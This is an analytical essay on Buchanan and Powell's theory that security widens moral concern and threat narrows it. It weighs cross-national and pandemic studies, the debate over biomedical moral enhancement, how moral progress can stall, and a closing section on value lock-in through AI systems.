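Eugenics fits the theory less neatly in other ways. The supposed enemies were fellow citizens, not a rival group, and Buchanan and Powell leave to later work a full account of how societies turn their own members into outsiders. In chapter 11, they note that reform-minded eugenicists in Scandinavia worried that a generous welfare state could not last unless people with desirable social traits had more children, or people with undesirable ones had fewer. These reformers did not share the conservatives' fear of biological decline, and their reasoning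 looks more like calculation than a response to danger. It is also unclear which moral gain eugenics reversed, since the book treats concern for severely disabled people as a feature of present-day morality.

### How mistaken fear creates real enemies

A group that wrongly believes its neighbours are hostile may arm itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that the neighbours can mistake even purely defensive steps for aggression and respond in kind, which seems to confirm the original fear. Similarly, when a majority forces a minority into slums, the crime and disease that follow appear to justify keeping the minority there. People who are ostracised also come to see those who exclude them as less than human.

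Buchanan and Powell find the same pattern in the origins of the Second World War. Leaders in Germany, Italy and Japan believed that nations were locked in a struggle for survival and that each must control all the resources its economy needed. Anyone who believes this has reason to strike first. Their attacks wrecked the institutions that had supported peace, and created the dangerous world the leaders had imagined. The democracies then produced dehumanising propaganda of their own and bombed civilians in German and Japanese cities.

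The spiral can also run in the other direction. In Buchanan and Powell's account, security weakens hostility, and less hostility makes further security possible.

### Does wealth widen moral concern?

If security and inclusion cause each other, a correlation between them cannot show how much either contributes. The historical evidence for the luxury good hypothesis is mainly timing. Condemnation of slavery and concern for animals became widespread roughly when productivity began to rise rapidly in Britain and western Europe, from the mid-eighteenth century. Jains, Hindus and Buddhists had practised vegetarianism long before, but Buchanan and Powell suggest that they may have done so to escape the cycle of rebirth and not for the animals' sake. This reading suits the hypothesis, but these traditions also teach non-violence toward living things.

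Literacy, science and stronger states developed in the same few countries over the same period, so this history is closer to one case than to many. Sudden shocks provide better evidence, and Buchanan and Powell cite research finding that xenophobia rises during severe economic downturns and that distrust of outsiders grows in war zones. These findings show that hardship makes people more hostile, but not that wealth leads people to grant outsiders moral standing.

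In *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing that claim. They asked 6,665 people, recruited through universities in 36 countries, how much moral concern they had for 30 beings and things, from relatives and foreigners to villains, animals and plants. Each answer scored between 0 and 3, so the maximum total was 90, and the average was about 46. Only about 4% of the variation in scores was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. National income, general prosperity, democracy and the homicide rate did not predict the scores. Within countries, people who trusted others more had slightly wider moral concern.

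This result fits poorly with the luxury good hypothesis, which implies that people in rich, safe countries should score higher, but it does not refute the hypothesis. University students in a poor country may lead fairly secure lives, and richer countries were overrepresented in the sample. Kirkland and colleagues also entered income, prosperity and democracy into the same analysis, and because these tend to go together, their separate effects are hard to detect. The total score combines concern for foreigners with concern for plants, and people can give generous answers in a questionnaire without having to act on them.

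In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) used nationally representative surveys of 64,000 people in 60 countries to measure how far people's altruism depends on their relationship to the person who benefits. People extended trust more widely in countries with more universalist populations. Differences between countries were consistent with the idea that economic incentives and democracy partly shape the scope of altruism. This supports Buchanan and Powell's emphasis on institutions more than it supports a simple link with wealth.

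Poverty does not seem to make people less willing to help, either. In the 67-country study *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder reported stronger intentions to help others. The link was stronger in India than in Sweden. People may have been thinking of helping their own community.

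### Prejudice during the pandemic

COVID-19 made it possible to test the second hypothesis, because a real threat of infection rose quickly and later declined. *The anatomy of prejudice during pandemic lockdowns* (Kempthorne, Yogeeswaran and colleagues, 2024) used an annual survey of New Zealanders that was under way when the country locked down in March 2020. It compared 1,648 people who answered during the lockdown with 28,679 who answered in the months before it, adjusting for each person's answers from the previous year.

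Warmth toward Chinese people was 0.11 standard deviations lower during the lockdown. It was also lower toward immigrants (0.10), refugees (0.09), Indians (0.08) and Muslims (0.07), who had no particular connection with the virus. Ratings of Māori, Pacific peoples and New Zealanders of European descent did not detectably change. This fits the theory well, since a threat associated with one foreign group reduced warmth toward others. But the changes were small, and the study cannot separate fear of disease from other effects of the lockdown.

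Dutch evidence points the other way. Fan, Tybur and Van Lange (2024), in *Salience of infectious diseases did not increase xenophobia during the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed people four times between May 2020 and June 2022, starting with 1,011 participants and ending with 537. Average worry about disease fell from 5.00 to 3.91 on a seven-point scale, but attitudes to immigrants did not change. Individuals also did not become more favourable to immigrants as their own worry declined. The survey began after the pandemic did, so it could have missed an early rise in prejudice that then persisted. But Fan and colleagues cite another Dutch study in which prejudice was no higher in May 2020 than in 2017.

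Participants in the Dutch study cared much more about culture. When a newcomer was described as embracing Dutch norms, they rated immigration by people like him at 5.29 out of 7, compared with 3.92 when he was described as rejecting them. Buchanan and Powell count a clash of values as a threat cue, so they could cite this result as support for their theory, but a preference for similar people would also explain it.

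In a British study, *Reductions in perceived COVID‐19 threat amid UK's mass public vaccination programme*, people avoided outsiders less as they felt less threatened by the virus, but their prejudice did not decline. If that is typical, removing a threat may restore contact between groups without restoring moral concern.

### Could any evidence count against the theory?

Buchanan and Powell anticipate the complaint that no single observation could falsify their theory. They answer that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard for judging theories. They say a critic would have to show that their theory cannot explain most of what matters about moral progress and regression.

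Buchanan and Powell are right that one awkward result rarely refutes a broad theory. But their test is too easy to pass, because they can explain almost any outcome. If a safe society is hostile to outsiders, they can appeal to cultural delay, false beliefs about danger, or the lack of a free press. To avoid this, researchers have to measure how threatened people feel separately from how hostile they are, as Fan and colleagues did. The theory then makes predictions that can fail, and the prediction about disease did fail in the Netherlands. The reply is therefore inadequate, but Buchanan and Powell did not need it, because they could have specified in advance which threats should change which attitudes, and by how much.

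### From tolerance to moral standing

Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that threats provoke exclusion but deny that this explains inclusion. Buchanan and Powell had already conceded that people who feel safe may still treat outsiders only as useful partners. Persson and Savulescu see a worse problem in the book's description of altruism and exclusion as "two sides of the same adaptive coin", because if people cannot have one without the other, full inclusion is impossible.

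The first charge is sound. Abolitionists used testimony, pictures and argument to get people to see slaves as beings with moral standing. Safety may have made the public more receptive to these methods, but it does not explain why they worked. The second charge goes too far, because the book presents favouritism as a strong tendency, not an unbreakable law.

Persson and Savulescu also criticise the comparison with water fleas. A flea that has grown armour keeps it even if the water becomes safe, whereas human hostility can lie dormant in peacetime and return when a threat appears. Dormant hostility is a better model of regression because it explains how a population that has been peaceful for decades can quickly turn on a minority.

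In their own account, altruism needed conflict to evolve but can survive without it. It can spread to outsiders who cooperate and bring benefits. People can also choose to imagine another's pain, which tends to arouse sympathy unless fear or disgust prevents it. Imagining others' pain might explain concern for those with nothing to offer, which cooperation cannot explain.

### The dispute over biomedical enhancement

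Persson and Savulescu doubt that social reform will be enough. They want research into biomedical moral enhancement, which uses drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes to strengthen moral motives. Technology now lets people harm distant strangers and future generations, while people's capacity to care about them has barely grown. Governments could punish those who do too little about climate change or global poverty, but voters who care little about the victims are unlikely to support such laws. Enhancement might also act directly on exclusivist responses, making them harder to trigger. Persson and Savulescu say it would have to accompany moral reasoning and admit that nobody yet knows how well it would work.

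Buchanan and Powell had answered earlier versions of this argument in chapter 11 of the book. Their most specific objection concerns oxytocin, a hormone that can increase empathy. Its benefits tend to go to a person's own group, and it can increase hostility to others when groups compete. In their view, the world's great moral problems come more from misdirected empathy than from too little of it. False beliefs are a further obstacle, since no drug will persuade someone that climate change, for example, is real.

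They also doubt that enhancement could arrive in time. It would have to reach whole populations, including those of dictatorships, within a few years, and the people with the most exclusivist views would have the least reason to accept it. Organising this would require international agreement and enforcement on an enormous scale. Buchanan and Powell argue that if culture could achieve that, it could not be too weak to solve the original problems. Institutions already have a record of success. Courts have made it safer to deal with strangers, rules against nepotism have limited favouritism toward relatives, and developed democracies almost never fight one another. Buchanan and Powell still think biomedical research is worth pursuing, but they expect little from it.

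Persson and Savulescu reply that even weak moral motives can be enough to lead people to strengthen them. For example, someone who expects to be tempted to fly for convenience might take a drug beforehand that strengthens their resolve. This shows how one person could benefit, but not how rival governments would agree on a programme. Their question about who would vote for demanding laws is harder to dismiss. Buchanan and Powell's best answer is abolition, since Parliament accepted heavy costs for the sake of people who had no vote and could not repay it. But abolition did not require British households to change how they travelled, ate and heated their homes, as a serious climate policy might.

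## After 2018: would moral progress continue, or could it be frozen?

If Buchanan and Powell are right, whether moral progress continues depends on the conditions people live in and on what they believe about those conditions. Buchanan and Powell argue that evolution does not show that moral concern has reached its limit. It also does not guarantee that concern will widen further, or that people will keep the gains they have made.

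Buchanan and Powell also have a bolder hope, quoted in the philosopher Allan Gibbard's review of their book, that a full theory might one day let people "ensure that the arc of the moral universe continues to bend steadily" toward progress. Their current theory is not enough for this, because it identifies only some of the conditions for progress. Gibbard points out that people can also revise their norms for the worse, and that nobody can yet explain why people find one moral thought convincing and another not.

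Buchanan and Powell recommend three tasks to anyone who wants wide moral concern to last:

- Relieve harsh conditions wherever they persist, including in parts of rich countries. This means reducing disease and violence, raising productivity and building institutions through which groups can cooperate peacefully.
- Prevent those conditions from returning elsewhere, and prevent people from wrongly believing that they have returned.
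- Stop demagogues from using the media, schools and public trust in experts to dismantle the practices that widened moral concern.

Stopping demagogues is the riskiest of these tasks, because somebody has to decide who the demagogues are. In the 1950s and 1960s, many white Southerners blamed "outside agitators" for the civil rights movement. A government with the power to silence agitators could have used that power against the movement. Buchanan and Powell say no elite should take it upon itself to guide humanity toward moral progress, but they do not explain how to restrain demagogues without giving somebody such power.

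### Designing a moral environment

Buchanan's *Précis* (2020) summarises a sequel, *Our Moral Fate*, which is more ambitious about what people could do. The sequel adds an explanation of why inclusivist morality came so late. Humans became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they could sustain moral commitments that did nothing for their reproductive success. Buchanan calls this "surplus reproductive success". It made inclusion possible, but people also needed mass literacy, greater prosperity and a culture in which they expected reasons from one another.

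Buchanan concludes that people could eventually take charge of their own morality. If they learned enough about how different surroundings affect moral thinking, they could create surroundings that favour inclusion. He calls this "moral institutional design" and thinks it might be the highest expression of human autonomy.

The sequel is also gloomier about politics. It offers an account of how societies turn their own members into outsiders, a subject the 2018 book had postponed. Buchanan argues that groups competing for power within a society develop ideologies that unite their members against the others. These ideologies present every dispute as a winner-takes-all emergency and portray opponents as incapable of reasoning, so that arguing or compromising with them seems pointless. He suggests that cultural selection may now favour this tribalism so strongly that it is driving democracy to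 extinction. This is a conjecture, and supporting it would require showing that tribal movements gain and keep power more reliably than movements willing to compromise.

Moral institutional design could also serve the wrong people, since a ruler who knew how to create surroundings that favour inclusion would probably also know how to create ones that favour obedience.

### How progress could stop

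A real or imagined threat could reverse moral progress. Progress could also stall because people keep inherited norms after the conditions that produced them have gone, or because powerful people deliberately lock in the values of their own time.

A reversal might be hard to undo. Buchanan and Powell cite research that links exclusivist attitudes to dogmatism, closed-mindedness and fear of uncertainty. People with these traits are less willing to examine their own values. Fear could therefore narrow a society's moral concern and weaken its ability to notice the mistake.

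The herders' honour culture persisted in the American South after it had stopped being useful. Buchanan and Powell think newcomers from the North probably played a significant part in the region's shift toward inclusion. If so, the shift came partly from a change in who lived there, which is less encouraging than if Southerners had all changed their minds.

In chapter 8, Buchanan and Powell explain why people keep harmful norms. Some norms are so closely tied to a group's identity that abandoning them would disrupt much else. Others persist because anyone who abandoned them alone would suffer for it. A Chinese family that refused to bind its daughter's feet would have damaged her chances of marriage, even if most other families also disliked the practice. Families avoided this problem by joining pledge societies, whose members gave up the custom together.

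Norms can also survive because they benefit the powerful. Colonial rulers designed police forces and courts to protect themselves from the population, and after independence many new governments kept them for the same purpose. Ideologies help preserve such arrangements by keeping out ideas that might undermine them. Even the people who suffer under them may accept the ideology, since rebellion is dangerous and usually fails.

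Inertia of this kind has delayed progress without freezing it. Duelling and footbinding lasted long after many people saw the harm in them, but both ended. One reason for hope, according to Buchanan and Powell, is that young people learn norms from their peers, including those in neighbouring cultures, as well as from their parents. A ruler who wanted to freeze a society's values permanently would have to cut off these outside influences.

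### Why present values should stay open to revision

In chapter 3, Buchanan and Powell give the main argument against freezing today's values because they seem better than those of the past. They defend what they call a provisional conception of moral progress. They list different types of progress, including better compliance with valid norms and better moral motivation, and present the list as the best account available for now. They refuse to define progress as closer compliance with a fixed set of norms.

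Their argument starts from the fact that earlier generations were badly wrong about parts of morality. The causes of those mistakes, such as prejudice and self-serving reasoning, are still present, so it would be surprising if people today had avoided similar mistakes. Some apparent progress may not be progress. For example, Buchanan and Powell suggest that in an unjust society that gives unmarried mothers little support, the norm against having children outside marriage might do women more good than harm. Giving it up too soon could then be a mistake.

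This argument does not assume that morality is a matter of opinion. If there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks, people can still be wrong about them. If valid norms are instead those that people would reach by ideal reasoning, people can be wrong about what those norms are, since they never reason under ideal conditions.

Buchanan and Powell argue that some conditions produce more reliable moral judgments than others. People judge better when they have accurate information, know how norms have changed before and hear from those whom a practice affects. Past errors therefore need not cast as much doubt on the judgment that abolishing slavery was progress as they do on some other moral judgments.

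Great inequality makes judgment worse. Buchanan and Powell retell an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, who quoted a letter by an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes to her daughter as an affectionate grandmother, then casually mentions a tax protest in a nearby village. The authorities had broken its leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, and she approves of the example this sets. Inequality also hides evidence, because women who receive almost no education have little chance to display the abilities that others deny they have.

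People may therefore need to reduce inequality before they can properly judge how much equality justice requires. A defender of hierarchy could object, with some justification, that this builds a liberal conclusion into the test. But anyone who wants to know how a practice affects people, whether liberal or not, has reason to listen to those people.

Standards for how progress is achieved may change too. Britain abolished slavery in its empire without a civil war, whereas abolition in the United States came through a war that killed around 700,000 combatants. If peaceful reform became easier, people might eventually stop counting changes made through avoidable violence as progress.

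### Near and distant ideals

Buchanan and Powell use a dilemma from the political philosopher Gerald Gaus to reject measuring progress by how close a society has come to an ideal. People can understand and assess an ideal close to their present society, but it probably shares that society's blind spots. A distant ideal may avoid them, but people know too little about it to tell whether it is possible or would be good to live in.

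Suppose the ideal is a society in which everybody loves everybody equally and works only for the general good. Its defenders might say that its inhabitants would be different from us and would flourish there. But we know even less about such people, so the ideal becomes harder to assess. A vaguer ideal gives no guidance until somebody fills in the details, and then the dilemma returns.

The same dilemma is a reason not to fix a set of values permanently. Fixing familiar values may preserve present injustices, while fixing radically new ones would bind future generations to values we can only guess are right.

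Gaus recommends small improvements because people can judge these more reliably. Buchanan and Powell largely agree, but they warn that small reforms may leave the deepest injustices untouched. To guard against this, they say, disadvantaged people must have a real voice in public debate, and society must tolerate bold "experiments of living" that show what a different way of life would be like.

Animals, infants and people not yet born cannot speak for themselves in public debate, so others have to speak for them. Buchanan and Powell find it especially encouraging that concern for animals grew through the efforts of human campaigners. But an animal cannot correct an advocate who misunderstands what it needs.

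Experiments let people test a moral change before everyone adopts it. Some places legalised same-sex marriage before others, so people could see that the harm conservatives had predicted did not follow. Some conservatives reply that society is a seamless web, in which a small change can unravel everything. Buchanan and Powell answer that such a society could never have adapted to new circumstances, because adapting requires changing some parts without disrupting the rest. This is a good answer to the general claim, but it leaves open which parts reformers can safely change.

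Buchanan and Powell say that the harms of gradual experiments will be contained and reversible. One of their own examples, genetic modification that children inherit, does not fit this claim well. Repealing a law that permits it would not undo the changes in people already born.

### Is wider concern always progress?

Sterelny (2019), in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*, agrees with Buchanan and Powell that evolution does not rule out inclusive moralities. But he argues that they assume, without defending it, that moral obligations do not depend on particular relationships. On a relational view, obligations arise from relationships such as those between parents and children or members of a community, so widening moral concern to people outside these relationships would not obviously be an improvement. He also says that the theory lacks an account of the natural facts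 that make moral claims true, and doubts that such an account would support the theory's liberal conclusions.

He is right that Buchanan and Powell rely on assumptions they don't prove. They say in chapter 8 that they take a broadly liberal moral perspective for granted. Their theory can explain why moral concern widens or narrows, but someone who accepted the whole explanation could still deny that the widening was good.

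Buchanan and Powell write that, even for a liberal, greater inclusion is not always better, and that expanding moral concern indefinitely might have serious moral drawbacks. They leave open how people can tell when inclusion has gone too far, and how to give outsiders their due without neglecting family and friends.

This caveat is about how to balance duties to outsiders against special ties, so it does not answer Sterelny, who asks why those duties exist at all. A better reply is that special obligations, like parental love, are compatible with universal moral standing. A relational view that rejected inclusion altogether would imply that hurting a stranger's child does not wrong the child, which few people would accept. But this reply supports only basic protections for outsiders and does not show how much help people owe them.

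### Protecting gains without freezing them

Under Buchanan and Powell's theory, if fear can quickly destroy moral gains, people have reason to protect them with constitutions and courts that a frightened majority cannot easily override. But if people are often wrong about morality, they also have reason to keep their values open to change. In the 1920s, many educated people thought eugenics was progress, and if they had been able to make their values permanent, they might have made forced sterilisation permanent too.

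A promising solution is to entrench the conditions under which people can discover and correct moral mistakes, while leaving most particular values open to revision. These conditions would include free expression, education, political rights for disadvantaged people and room for experiments in living. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues that a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

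This reduces the conflict but does not remove it. The conditions for revision already involve a moral commitment, since giving disadvantaged people a real voice treats them as people who count. Open institutions can also help exclude people, as when eugenicists used a free press to spread their ideas. And revision can be slow, and people should not be left unprotected in the meantime.

For these reasons a society probably needs to entrench some protections as well, such as the ban on slavery. It could make moral standing harder to take away than to extend, because wrongly denying standing could permit atrocities, while wrongly granting it might waste resources or restrict people's freedom for no good reason. But Buchanan and Powell's warning about excessive inclusion still applies, so even extensions of moral standing should remain open to challenge.

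The philosopher Rahel Jaeggi goes further in treating progress as a process. According to Sauer's *Trust the Process* (2025), she understands it as a form of learning from experience that blocks regression, rather than defining it by a list of improvements. Buchanan and Powell also value learning, but they keep a provisional list. An advantage of the list is that it can identify what makes a change right. Abolition was right because it freed people from slavery, though a good process can give people confidence that it was right.

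### Value lock-in through AI

Some researchers worry that artificial intelligence could freeze human values, either by accident or because someone uses it to do so. Buchanan and Powell's argument is about human societies, so applying it to AI is an inference.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes an accidental route to lock-in, which it defines more narrowly than usual, as a population becoming confident in false beliefs through a feedback loop. Language models learn from what people write, people adopt ideas from the models, and new models learn those ideas from people's writing. In a mathematical model of how people update their beliefs, this loop led to lock-in when people trusted the AI too much. In simulations, the diversity of ideas fell before lock-in was complete, so a loss of diversity could be an early warning.

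The paper also examined WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, and found some loss of conceptual diversity around the release of new model versions. This only partly supports the hypothesis, because people whose conversations become more alike may still be able to change their minds. If the effect is real, it could still weaken one of Buchanan and Powell's safeguards, experiments in living, which require people with unusual ideas.

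The way developers give AI systems their values could also cause lock-in. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) modelled how norms might change in a population that uses AI frequently, and warned of lock-in when the systems' values do not adapt as human values change. On Buchanan and Powell's theory, adaptation is also dangerous, because if a demagogue persuaded most people that a minority was a threat, an AI system that followed prevailing norms would become more hostile to that minority too.

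*ProgressGym* (2024) proposes that AI systems should learn how moral progress happens. It uses nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent past periods. Its tests measure how well an algorithm follows changing values, predicts future moral progress and manages how people and AI influence each other's values.

Prediction is the most doubtful of these aims if Buchanan and Powell are right that morality has no steady tendency to improve. An algorithm that extrapolated from early twentieth-century American writing might have predicted growing support for eugenics and labeled it progress. Historical texts also come mainly from people who could write and publish, so they underrepresent the disadvantaged people whose voices Buchanan and Powell consider essential.

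Even an AI system that constantly updates its values might be locked into one framework for understanding them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that new data about people's preferences can change what a system aims at without changing this framework, and that the framework must be open to revision too. Buchanan and Powell ask people for the same openness when they say that today's understanding of moral progress may be mistaken. But people have often reasoned their way to excluding others, and an AI system that could revise its own framework might do so too. Buchanan and Powell's safeguards suggest testing such revisions on a small scale first and giving the people affected a real say in whether to keep them.
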